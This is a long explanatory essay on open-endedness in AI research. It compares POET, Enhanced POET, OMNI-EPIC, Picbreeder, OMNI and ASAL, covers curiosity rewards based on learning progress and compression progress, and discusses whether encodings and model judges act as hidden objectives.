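*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) notes that "open-ended" can describe a process that never stops or one with no specific objective. A system stuck in a repeating cycle runs forever even though it has already reached its end state, while a dice roll has no goal but ends in a second. The hidden-objective critique is mostly about goals, whereas a narrow encoding threatens a search's ability to keep going.

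Banzhaf et al. (2016) sort novelty by how much it changes an observer's model of the system. *Variation* gives a new value to something already in the model, such as the size of a finch's beak. *Innovation* requires a new type of thing, such as a new species in an ecosystem. *Emergence* requires a new concept, as when single cells first form a multicellular organism. They call a system open-ended only if it can keep producing innovation or emergence.

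Taylor uses a similar division but calls the three kinds exploratory, expansive and transformational. In a world of simulated creatures, a limb of a new length would be exploratory. Legs would be expansive if every earlier creature had moved like a snake, and flight would be transformational if every earlier creature had stayed on the ground. He measures novelty against the model an observer had at the start, so flight would still be transformational if it evolved a second time. Banzhaf and colleagues update the model as they go, so they count the first multicellular organism as emergence but a similar later one as only an innovation.

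Taylor also disagrees with Banzhaf and colleagues about variation. He thinks endless exploratory novelty is a kind of open-endedness, because even a finite space can be too large for evolution to search completely. A genotype of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible settings. Banzhaf and colleagues say a finite space is not strictly open-ended, but that a system can be *effectively* open-ended if it still has room for further innovation or emergence. They expect computers to run out of room sooner than nature does. If each entity consists of ten entities from the level below, an entity nine levels up contains a billion basic parts, all of which have to fit in memory.

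A fixed encoding allows exploratory novelty. Whether it allows the other kinds depends on the candidates' world. Taylor argues that nature never had to add possibilities, because physics and chemistry already contained them and organisms only had to find uses for them. For example, a part that evolved for its mechanical properties may also have useful electrical ones. Some parts also do new things in combination. Arranging subroutines in a new order can produce a program that does something none of them does alone, whereas connecting batteries in series only gives a higher voltage.

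Taylor's best artificial examples come from physical hardware. One is the "evolved radio" of Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who were trying to evolve an oscillator and got a circuit that picked up signals from nearby equipment. The parts in most software worlds have too few properties for such accidents to happen. In *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* (2021), Taylor repeats that the standard evolutionary processes can explore a space of possible phenotypes but can't by themselves expand it.

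In *Open-Endedness: Definitions and Shortcuts* (2016), Banzhaf and three colleagues ask whether a program with fixed code can be open-ended. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on the state of their neighbors. The code contains only cells, but an observer soon needs concepts such as "glider", a pattern that travels across the grid, to describe what happens. So fixed code can produce emergence, but Banzhaf and his colleagues doubt that it can do so continually, because the code can't directly use the gliders.

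The Game of Life can express far more than an undirected run is likely to reach. People have built working computers inside it that use gliders as signals, and the original rule runs them without any new code. New levels of organization can therefore build on old ones in a world whose rules never change. But people designed those computers, and a random starting pattern is unlikely to assemble one.

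### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that creates its own training tasks. POET pairs each obstacle course with an agent, a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. Eight numbers describe a course. Six are the lower and upper bounds on stump height, gap width and step height, and the other two are the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. A random seed fixes the exact layout.

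A run starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, and then repeats three operations:

1. The program mutates courses whose agents score at least 200, for example by raising a bound on stump height by 0.2. It makes up to 512 new courses and discards those on which the inherited agent scores below 50 or above 300. It gives priority to novel courses, and if too many pass the filter, it admits the ones with the lowest scores. Once there are 20 active courses, each new one displaces the oldest.
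2. Each agent trains on its own course.
3. The program tries agents on one another's courses and replaces any agent that a visitor outperforms.

An agent solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. The filter therefore admits courses that no current agent can solve, as long as at least one agent gets far enough to suggest it could learn to. Brant and Stanley's system rejects mazes that no current agent can solve, and Wang and colleagues say that its mazes can therefore become more complex only through drift.

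POET chooses its own tasks and their order, but its designers fixed the list of obstacles, the walker's body and the reward. The reward gives 130 points per unit of forward movement, minus small penalties for tilting and effort, and subtracts 100 points for a fall. Within each course, then, POET is an ordinary search with a fixed objective. Wang and colleagues argue that truly open-ended systems must eventually change the reward function too, but they left that for later work.

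To test whether the invented courses helped, the POET experiments trained new agents directly on hard courses that POET had solved, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on the one with rough ground and 13.6 on the one with high stumps. The agents had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, a very simple case of a deceptive reward, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

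In a second comparison, agents trained on a series of courses that grew steadily harder until they matched the target, using as much computation as POET had used to solve the target. Wang and colleagues set three thresholds for difficulty: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. Agents trained this way often solved courses that met one threshold, but they fell well short on courses that met two or three.

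Transfers between courses seem to explain much of the difference. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to move forward in a half-kneeling position. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up, and then transferred the standing version back to the flat course. With equal training, the kneeling gait scored 309 and the standing gait 349. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off in three further runs, POET solved no courses that met all three conditions.

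These are good results, but the comparison used only courses that POET had already solved. The attempts to breed finished Picbreeder images again have the same weakness. The comparison shows that POET solved courses that more direct methods could not, but not that it would solve a hard course chosen beforehand, which Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee.

They also say that it can eventually "max out" the difficulty. Stump height can't exceed 5 or gap width 10. If values change only by the given mutation increments, the possible ranges for stump height, gap width and step height, together with one to nine steps, make about 390 million combinations. Roughness varies continuously and each seed gives a new layout, so the program would never run out of courses, but a new seed mostly rearranges familiar obstacles. The walker's fixed body may also limit the difficulty before the encoding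 does, since a walker with legs of a certain length can't jump every gap that the eight numbers can describe.

### Enhanced POET

The original POET used the same hand-picked features to build a course and to judge its novelty, so a designer who wanted to add a new kind of obstacle had to rewrite both the course generator and the novelty measure. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) separated the two and introduced a new method for each.

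The new measure of novelty, PATA-EC, compares courses by how the agents rank on them. The program runs every current and archived agent on a course and clips the scores, so that differences between agents that do very badly, or between agents that have already mastered the course, don't count. It then converts the scores to ranks, scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks, and the program calculates the novelty score as in novelty search, with *k* = 5.

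Suppose there are three agents, and the program clips their scores to the range 50 to 300. Agent A walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

| Course | Scores of A, B, C | Ranks of A, B, C | Distance from flat course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 200, 260, 290 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 |
| Slightly rough | 160, 220, 250 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 |
| High stumps | 210, 90, 30 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 1.41 |

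The rough course is harder than the flat one for every agent, but it doesn't count as new because the agents rank in the same order on both. The course with stumps counts as new because it reverses that order. Even 20 agents can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, so the possible courses will probably run out before the possible rankings do.

Wang and colleagues describe PATA-EC as completely independent of domain-specific information. That is true of the formula, which doesn't mention stumps or gaps. But PATA-EC compares courses by how the walkers rank on them, and the ranks depend on a reward for walking forward efficiently. Two courses that look nothing alike count as the same if the walkers rank in the same order on both. A different reward could produce different rankings on the same courses. The designer no longer has to specify which features of a course matter, but her choice of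 reward still affects which ones do.

For the courses, they replaced the eight numbers with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), the kind of network that also encodes Picbreeder's images. The network takes a position along the course and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutations can add units and connections, so the ground can take on ever finer and more irregular shapes and isn't limited to a list of obstacles.

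The network still assigns only one height to each position, so the ground can't have an overhang, a door or a moving platform. The walker's body and the reward also stayed the same. In Taylor's terms, the richer encoding gives POET a far larger space to explore, but that space still excludes courses that require a tool or a second walker.

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds to the count only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far, and if POET later solves it. This is better than counting every course, because a program could generate endless unsolvable ones. By this measure, POET kept making progress with the richer encoding after it had slowed down with the original one. But a count that is still rising when a run stops doesn't show whether the supply of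 new solvable courses is endless or just very large. ANNECS also gives a minor variation on an old challenge the same weight as a new kind of challenge.

### AdA and the size of a task space

A very large task space doesn't prevent a plateau. AdA is an agent that trains in XLand2, a three-dimensional simulated world with about 25 billion possible tasks. Each task combines a world layout with a game, and the training program favors tasks from which the agent can learn most. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) interpret AdA's published results as showing that novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. They think AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended with ten times as much computation.

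Trying each of the 25 billion tasks once in 30 days would take about 9,600 tasks per second. The agent probably didn't need to try them all for novelty to decline, because many must require similar skills. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long a task space will keep producing novelty. A better guide would be the number of tasks that still require something new from an agent that has mastered the others, although that is hard to calculate in advance.

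It is also unclear how much the task space contributed to the plateau. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to both the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, and note that enlarging either one helped. The flattening curve alone therefore does not show that the search had exhausted a hidden objective, because the plateau arose partly from the agent being too small to learn more.

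POET is also expected to level off once its agents can solve every terrain its encoding can produce. That would be the clearest case of an encoding limiting what can be found, but the agents might well get stuck earlier on terrain their bodies can't cross.

### Environments written as code

The obvious next step is to write tasks in a general programming language. Jeff Clune, a co-author of both POET papers, has proposed looking for encodings that can express any learning environment. He calls them "Darwin complete", by analogy with Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation.

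OMNI-EPIC, which Clune introduced with Maxence Faldor and others in 2024, is an attempt to get close to this. A language model proposes each task and writes it as a program, including the objects, the reward and the test for success, so a task can have moving platforms or things to push. The kinds of obstacle and the reward can therefore vary, whereas POET fixed both. The physics simulator, the robot and the language models stay fixed, and a model also judges whether a task is interesting. Removing either the archive of past tasks or the judge reduced the measured variety of tasks.

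Hughes and colleagues cite OMNI-EPIC as early evidence that language models can guide exploration, but they think nobody has yet scaled code evolution to a general setting.

A universal language removes the first limit of an encoding but not the second. Any two universal languages can express the same environments. The shortest description of an environment in one is longer than in the other by at most a constant *c*, the length of a translator between them:

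*K₁*(*x*) ≤ *K₂*(*x*) + *c*.

The constant can determine what a search finds, even though it hardly matters in theory because it is the same for every environment. If a program writes descriptions by tossing a coin for each bit, each additional bit halves the chance of producing a particular description. If an environment takes 50 bits to describe in one universal language and 1,050 in another, the program is 2^1000 times less likely to produce it in the second, and could realistically find it only in the first.

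A further problem is that most random changes to code produce a program that doesn't run or does nothing of interest. Any change to POET's eight numbers gives a course that an agent can at least attempt, but only because the encoding is limited to a narrow range of environments.

Language models are useful here because the changes they make are likely to be meaningful. Hughes and colleagues suggest using them to vary candidates as well as to select them, since they have learned from vast amounts of human writing. A model asked to make a walking task harder may add a slippery floor or a heavy load, whereas a random edit would usually break the program. But which tasks are easy to reach then depends on the model's training data. The model readily produces tasks that resemble things people have written about, but it may almost never produce tasks that nobody has imagined, even though the language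 could express them.

### Learned worlds and the internet

A program can also learn its worlds from data, without code for each one. A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what happens next from past events and the agent's actions. Hughes and colleagues point to Genie, a world model from 2024, and the video generator Sora as signs that such networks could be used as simulators. They hope that combining world models with learned reward models will give agents much larger and more realistic task spaces.

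Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, can turn a text prompt into a world that a user can move through in real time. According to the company, these worlds stay consistent for a few minutes. That is long enough for an agent to find its way around a building, but not to plant a crop and come back to harvest it. A world model can also be inaccurate for situations that were rare in its training data. An agent that looks for unusual situations will tend to find these errors, and what it learns from them may not hold anywhere else.

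Another proposal is to use the internet as the environment. Taylor had suggested something similar, with stock-trading software agents that find new data sources online and learn to use them. Unlike a list of obstacles, the internet grows during the run, and nobody can write down its contents beforehand. But people outside the program then supply some of the new tasks, and an agent restricted to a few kinds of website might still run out of new things to do.

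### When an encoding is a limit and when it is a bias

POET and Enhanced POET both use an encoding that is fixed before each run. Enhanced POET's CPPNs can grow, but the rule that turns them into terrain doesn't change. OMNI-EPIC can write a new reward for every task, but the programming language and simulator stay the same. Of the task spaces discussed here, only the internet changes for reasons outside the system.

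POET's courses predictably moved towards higher stumps and wider gaps. One cause is the starting point, since stumps and gaps can only grow from flat ground. Another is the admission rule, which favours courses with low scores when too many qualify. The eight numbers that encode a course don't cause the trend by themselves, because a mutation can lower a stump as well as raise it. Starting a run from a hard course that an agent has already solved would help separate the effects of the starting point and the admission rule. If the courses still kept getting harder, the admission rule would be the more likely cause.

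The original encoding can also run out of new kinds of course, as Wang and colleagues accept. It therefore limits the search, but the push towards difficulty comes mostly from other parts of POET. Environments written as code won't run out in any run, but the programming language and the model that writes the code bias the search by making some tasks much more likely than others.

That is probably a good trade, but it makes a plateau harder to explain. When POET stops producing new challenges, researchers can check whether its eight numbers have reached their maximum values. If a system that writes code stops, the language model may be repeating itself, the agent may be too small, or the simulator may lack the physics that new tasks would need. Researchers can look for the cause by changing the model, agent, or simulator one at a time and checking whether new tasks appear again.

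## People and language models as judges of what is interesting

A system that writes its own tasks as code can produce more tasks than any agent could train on, and many will be dull variations on earlier ones. OMNI-EPIC therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People made such judgments before language models could, and Picbreeder recorded their choices in detail.

### Pictures bred by choice and pictures bred to order

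Visitors to Picbreeder chose parents from 15 pictures at a time. The pictures came from CPPNs, the kind of network that also shapes Enhanced POET's terrain. New lines started from networks with five connections. One chain of visitors reached a picture of a skull after 74 generations, passing through pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. At 15 pictures per generation, they saw about 1,100 pictures.

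The failed attempts to breed finished Picbreeder pictures again with the site's own algorithm come from Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They chose six pictures as targets and replaced the visitors with a score for resemblance. The score compares two pictures at each of 128 by 128 points, by brightness and by the change in brightness from one point to the next. If a feature has the value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the difference counts as

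*d*(*c*, *t*) = 1 − e^(−5|*c* − *t*|).

The error is the average of *d* over all features, and the fitness is 1 minus the square of the error. A run succeeded if its fitness rose above 0.75. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation.

| Target | Successful runs | Average generations needed | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections | Connections on Picbreeder |
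|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

Each failed run went through 4.5 million pictures. Woolley and Stanley checked whether the score caused the failures by giving the program the right network structure for the simplest target and letting it adjust only the five weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, half the time within about 135 generations. They argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make things worse. The first seven or so pictures on the way to the original Eye looked nothing like an eye, and they would have scored even lower on a stricter measure.

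Their conclusion that the algorithm failed to find the pictures because they were made into objectives is too strong. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, also used the finished picture as the target, and they reproduced the skull almost perfectly by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. They first had to rearrange the network into regular layers. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, cite work in which evolution toward Picbreeder images went better once the search kept a diverse set of candidates. So the skull can be reached with a target, but resemblance to the target failed as a guide for mutation and selection.

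Comparing 1,100 pictures with 4.5 million is also less fair than it looks, because nobody on Picbreeder was trying to find that skull. It's a bit like comparing the chance that somebody wins a lottery with the chance that a particular person does. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that a person who tried to breed the skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail.

### The same skull from two networks

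The lottery problem doesn't affect the other result in the table: successful runs ended with larger networks than the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to scoring by resemblance, which rewards small local repairs that each add a bit of structure.

Kumar and colleagues examined how each of their two skull networks built the picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, so the two halves of the skull share most of their computation, while in the trained network the two sides don't become symmetric until the output layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Changing a single weight in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that mean nothing to a viewer.

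Two networks can therefore produce exactly the same image but differ in which variations they can easily learn to produce. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change one part of an image and then change it back, and checked what happened to the rest. Picbreeder networks preserved the untrained part much better, as long as their structure could accommodate the variation.

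Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, and later networks inherited the symmetry. But Picbreeder's algorithm also starts with small networks and adds to them, while gradient descent worked on a large one from the start. Growth alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the same algorithm produced Woolley and Stanley's oversized networks. Kumar and colleagues leave the cause open and don't claim that Picbreeder's search method is better than ordinary training.

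### Whether the objective sat in the visitors

A critic can accept all of this and still say that the objective was in people's heads, and the critic would be partly right. Kumar and colleagues suggest that visitors chose symmetric pictures early because people find regularity beautiful. Before the site opened, anyone could have predicted that it would collect faces and animals rather than gray blobs. Most networks of this kind draw blobs, so recognizable pictures are a small part of what the encoding can express.

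But this shared taste doesn't lead to a skull in particular, and the visitors' tastes otherwise differed. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* adds that a person's own criteria are likely to change during the search. Disagreement matters because a picture survives if even one visitor continues from it. Suppose that 1 visitor in 100 would continue from an odd picture. If 200 visitors see it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. Visitors with different tastes, even fixed ones, can therefore explore pictures that a single judge with the majority's taste would never pick.

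Sometimes the user does have the goal in mind. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones*, a person picked promising maze robots and could then start a short search from them, either for novelty or for higher fitness. This solved Lehman and Stanley's mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. The paper describes the person as following only hunches about what was interesting. But anyone who watches robots in a maze can recognize a dead end, so those hunches probably included a fair idea of the route to the exit, whereas Picbreeder's visitors had no comparable target.

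### OMNI and Goodhart's law

People get tired, so a typical session of breeding by hand lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Programs that seem to run without a person may also depend on one. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb, relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

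The alternative to a human or model judge is a formula for interest. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that every such formula runs into Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A novelty score, for example, only approximates interest. Unusual results may often be worth a look when nobody is selecting for them, but a program that selects for a high score can produce endless trivial differences that count as novel. Favoring tasks on which an agent is improving has a similar weakness, because an agent could spend forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways.

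Their proposal is to use a language model that has read a great deal of what people find interesting or boring. In its basic form, OMNI works like this:

1. The program periodically tests the agent on a list of tasks and gives each task a weight according to its learning progress.
2. A language model receives a description of the world, some examples, and the tasks the agent already does well. The prompt says that the agent should learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible".
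3. The model sorts the other tasks into interesting and boring.
4. The program multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and uses them as the probabilities of training on each task.

Suppose that "collect wood" and nine variants, from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood", all have the same learning progress. Without the model, the original task gets 10 percent of the training. If the model labels the nine variants boring, it gets about 99 percent. Because of the rescaling, the program turns to the boring tasks if progress on all the interesting ones drops to almost nothing.

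Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They chose 15 interesting tasks, then added 90 boring ones that mostly repeated them in larger numbers and 1,023 that the agent always failed. A task counted as learned when the agent succeeded 20 percent of the time. Agents trained on random tasks learned 4 tasks, 3 of them interesting. Agents trained on tasks chosen by learning progress alone learned 55, 9 of them interesting, and agents trained with OMNI learned 82, 14 of them interesting. In a second game, with 1,364 tasks, agents trained by the same three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

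A judge that perfectly applied Zhang and colleagues' own definition of interesting did hardly any better than the language model. This shows that the model's choices fit that definition, but not that the model can recognize something interesting that its designers hadn't thought of. OMNI's agents also learned more of the *boring* tasks, about 68 compared with 46 under learning progress alone. This is a better sign, since the model's choices were useful even for tasks it had given low priority.

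In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote the code to check whether agents had completed them. Agents learned 13 tasks with GPT-4's tasks, 2 with random tasks selected by learning progress, and none with random tasks alone. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 60 percent. But the random tasks could require up to ten conditions in a row, and most were too hard. GPT-4's advantage may come as much from proposing feasible tasks as from proposing interesting ones.

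Goodhart's law applies to the model judge too, as Zhang and colleagues say. They expect that the judge would stop being a good guide if a task generator were trained to satisfy its criteria, and they suggest correcting it with new human ratings. Their experiments don't test this. In Crafter, the judge sorted a list that people had written, so nothing in the system was learning to exploit it.

### ASAL's observer

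*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* doesn't ask a model for an opinion at all. The method, called ASAL, uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, as a measuring device. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists. Write *z*(*T*) for the list that belongs to a simulation's image at time *T*. ASAL looks for the simulation that makes this quantity as small as possible:

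average over *T* of [ max over earlier times *T′* of ⟨*z*(*T*), *z*(*T′*)⟩ ],

where the angle brackets measure similarity. Each image thus counts according to its resemblance to the most similar earlier one.

In a hypothetical example, three simulations each produce four images, and each image after the first is scored by its similarity to the most similar earlier image. A simulation that settles down might score 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00, an average of 0.92. One that flips between two patterns might score 0.60, 1.00 and 1.00, an average of 0.87. One that keeps changing might score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70, and it wins with the lowest average, 0.72. The formula compares each image with all earlier ones because comparing it only with the one just before would have favored the flipping pattern.

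The paper uses the formula to score all 262,144 grid worlds in a family that includes Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life scores in the top 5 percent, which is reassuring, although up to about 13,000 other worlds may score higher. The search over worlds simply optimizes a fixed score and ended once every world had been scored, so any open-endedness has to come from the world it selects.

In the paper, the researchers accept that CLIP's representation takes the place of an observer. Replacing CLIP can show how much this observer matters. In a related search for varied simulations, the researchers swapped it for DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and then for raw pixels. Both models produced variety that looked much more meaningful to people than the pixels did, and CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2. So the representation affects the search, but two models trained on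 large image collections steer it in similar directions. The researchers take this as a sign that the choice of model doesn't matter much, though a critic could take it as a sign that the two models share a bias.

### When a frozen judge is a fixed objective

The weights of OMNI's language model and of CLIP don't change during a run, but whether these models are fixed objectives depends on their inputs. A judge that rates one picture at a time from 1 to 5 is a function *J*(*x*) of the candidate alone, so its ranking of candidates stays the same throughout the run, as a ranking by closeness to a maze's exit would. If the judge also receives the history *H*, it is a function *J*(*x*, *H*), which has the same form as the novelty score. For example, OMNI's model can rate a task as interesting at first and as boring once the agent has mastered it, and ASAL penalizes an image that has appeared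 before.

Earle and colleagues provide a test by rebuilding Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the visitors. The models chose parents from 15 pictures for 20 generations, published the result, and could branch from one another's work. The researchers varied how many earlier steps of its session a model could see. To measure variety, they placed every picture in the archive in a space where similar pictures lie close together, then found the smallest size at which 100 equal balls could contain them all. Larger balls mean more variety. They did the same with captions of the pictures.

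| Who chose | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model with no memory | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Model that saw one earlier step | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model that saw ten earlier steps | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model that saw the full session | 0.595 | 0.697 |
| Models with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |

A model with no memory produced less variety than random choice. Giving it one earlier step raised variety to the level of random choice, but giving it ten lowered variety again, so access to history helps only if the model can use it. Earle and colleagues report that models with long histories sometimes behave erratically, for instance by mixing up the positions of pictures.

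The models weren't choosing at random, though. Their archives matched a list of 1,824 common objects better than random archives did. The models steered the search toward things with familiar names but didn't broaden it. People seem to have done both. Earle and colleagues find the human archive more evocative and more diverse. They compare two ancestries that end in a car. In the human line, the published pictures went from a face to an eye to a frog to the car. In the models' line, they went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then the car.

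In the last row of the table, giving the models a thousand different personality descriptions increased variety by both measures, while ten made almost no difference. This fits the idea that disagreement among judges, such as Picbreeder's many visitors, drives exploration. But the added personalities also filled the archive with nondescript, noisy pictures, some of which may be adversarial, meaning that the model detects something in them that a person would not. This is about the closest thing to a search exploiting its judge's errors, and it arose without anyone training a generator to do so. Some of the measured variety may also be noise, since a noisy picture can lie far from all the others.

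### Loss of variety over long runs

Other recent evidence supports the same conclusion less directly. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports 15 long simulations in which language models talked to one another without a set goal. Their conversations quickly narrowed to a small range of content, and separate runs resembled each other. On a measure of how many effectively different things a text contains, the models' score fell by 0.020 between the early and late phases, while Reddit discussions of the same topics scored 0.313 higher than the models. Most of the gap therefore did not build up late in the run. These models were generating text rather than selecting results, so the study is not direct evidence of how they would behave as judges.

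A search can collapse onto a few ideas even without a model as judge. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a language model proposed research ideas and learned from the results of running them. Near the end of training, two ideas accounted for 119 of the 128 sampled. The average reward had gone up, but the best results had not improved. Convergence in a judged search therefore isn't enough to show that the judge's taste caused it, because strong selection on any fixed reward might have done the same.

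However, a judge may not notice the convergence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring outputs one at a time can't reveal a loss of diversity, since each output may be excellent. A model judge can detect some of the loss, but only if it is asked about diversity and sees many outputs together.

### How far a broad judge answers the critique

Defenders of model judges can reply that a model trained on human culture is very different from a hand-made formula. It contains information about wood, kitchens and pickaxes, and it can identify "gather wood" and "collect wood" as the same task. In Crafter, OMNI still beat learning progress alone when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones. Zhang and colleagues also expect such judges to improve as language models do.

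This is a good reply to the charge that a formula for novelty can't distinguish a trivial difference from a real one, but a weaker reply to the charge of hidden bias, because a model can represent many tastes and still apply the most common one. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) cites findings that language models give similar answers to open-ended prompts, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. If their judgments are as uniform as their answers, a thousand calls to a model reflect something closer to one person's taste than to the tastes of a thousand people.

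The tastes of Picbreeder's visitors don't meet the three tests for a hidden objective. Individual tastes changed, and nobody fixed them in advance. Visitors did share a lasting liking for faces and symmetry that predictably shaped the results, but this is better called a bias. It is unknown whether that liking could have been used up, since the site closed around 2016.

A frozen model that rates each result on its own is a hidden objective in the full sense. Its rule is fixed, it gives higher ratings to familiar themes that a person could list after a few trial ratings, and the search can't improve its score once its results get the top rating. If the same model is also given the search's history, its ranking can keep changing, so it works more like a bias. How long the ranking keeps changing depends partly on the domain. Crafter had only 15 interesting tasks, and OMNI's agents had learned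 14 of them by the end.

Such a judge can also stop finding results interesting because it can no longer tell new ones from old ones. Swapping in a second model is an easy way to check for this, but the check will miss any blind spot the two models share. Showing people a sample of the rejected results and counting how many they would have kept would be slower but more informative.

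## Learning progress and compression progress as general drives

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, object that OMNI's language model learned from people how to judge what is interesting, and what helps a person learn may not help a program. They favor rewarding a program for its own improvement instead. The formula for such a reward is fixed, but it doesn't refer to mazes, obstacles or pictures. If it works in every domain, the designer no longer has to decide what counts as interesting in each one, so this is the most ambitious answer to the hidden-objective critique.

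### Why rewarding error fails

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) traces the idea to his 1990 programs, which predicted their sensory input and received a reward proportional to the prediction error. This design relied on what he calls an optimistic assumption, that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. The assumption fails for a screen of random static, where the error stays high although there is nothing to learn, so the program keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

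*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested agents in a simulated maze containing such a TV, which changed channels at random when the agent took an action. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned drastically more slowly, although some eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

The trap doesn't have to be truly random. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) imagine a robot that keeps running into a wall at speed. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but the robot can't sense enough about its body and the wall to predict it.

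One remedy is to reward the agent only for prediction errors about things it can influence. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails once the agent has a remote control for the TV. The first proposed remedy, from 1991, was to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself.

### Learning progress on three tasks

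Oudeyer and colleagues define learning progress as the drop in a smoothed error curve:

*LP*(*t*) = *ē*(*t* − *τ*) − *ē*(*t*),

where *ē*(*t*) is the mean squared prediction error over recent attempts at the same kind of task, and *τ* is how many attempts back the comparison goes. They typically averaged over about 25 attempts and set *τ* to 15.

Suppose a program practices predicting a lamp that blinks regularly, a screen of static and a complicated melody. The table gives its average error in six blocks of practice, with the progress since the previous block in brackets.

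| Block | Lamp | Static | Melody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.10 (0.30) | 0.50 (0) | 0.46 (0.02) |
| 3 | 0.02 (0.08) | 0.50 (0) | 0.36 (0.10) |
| 4 | 0.02 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.16 (0.20) |
| 5 | 0.02 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.06 (0.10) |
| 6 | 0.02 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.06 (0) |

A reward for error would favor the static in every block. A reward for progress favors the lamp at first and shifts to the melody in block 3, when the program has nearly mastered the lamp. By block 6, the progress reward is zero for every task.

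The program has to compare errors within one kind of task. If it compared its latest error with the previous one regardless of task, it could earn 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 by turning from the static to the lamp, which is more than it earns for any real learning in the table. Oudeyer and colleagues found this flaw in earlier systems. Their robot therefore sorts its experiences into regions, which it splits as examples accumulate, and measures progress separately in each.

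They tested the method on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker, which had to predict its distance from a toy. One range of sound frequencies made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. A third made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot wasn't programmed with these ranges. After about 250 steps of trying everything, it concentrated on making the toy jump, and later on the sounds that kept the toy still.

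Over 100 runs, the robot learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random. The random robot was ahead at first because the other was spending its time on the easy case. The 2.6 figure measures learning only in the range the researchers already considered interesting.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's version replaces prediction error with the length of a description. Let *h* be the history of everything the agent has observed and done, and let *C*(*p*, *h*) be the length in bits of a program *p* that reproduces it. When learning turns *p*_old into *p*_new, the agent earns

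*r* = *C*(*p*_old, *h*) − *C*(*p*_new, *h*).

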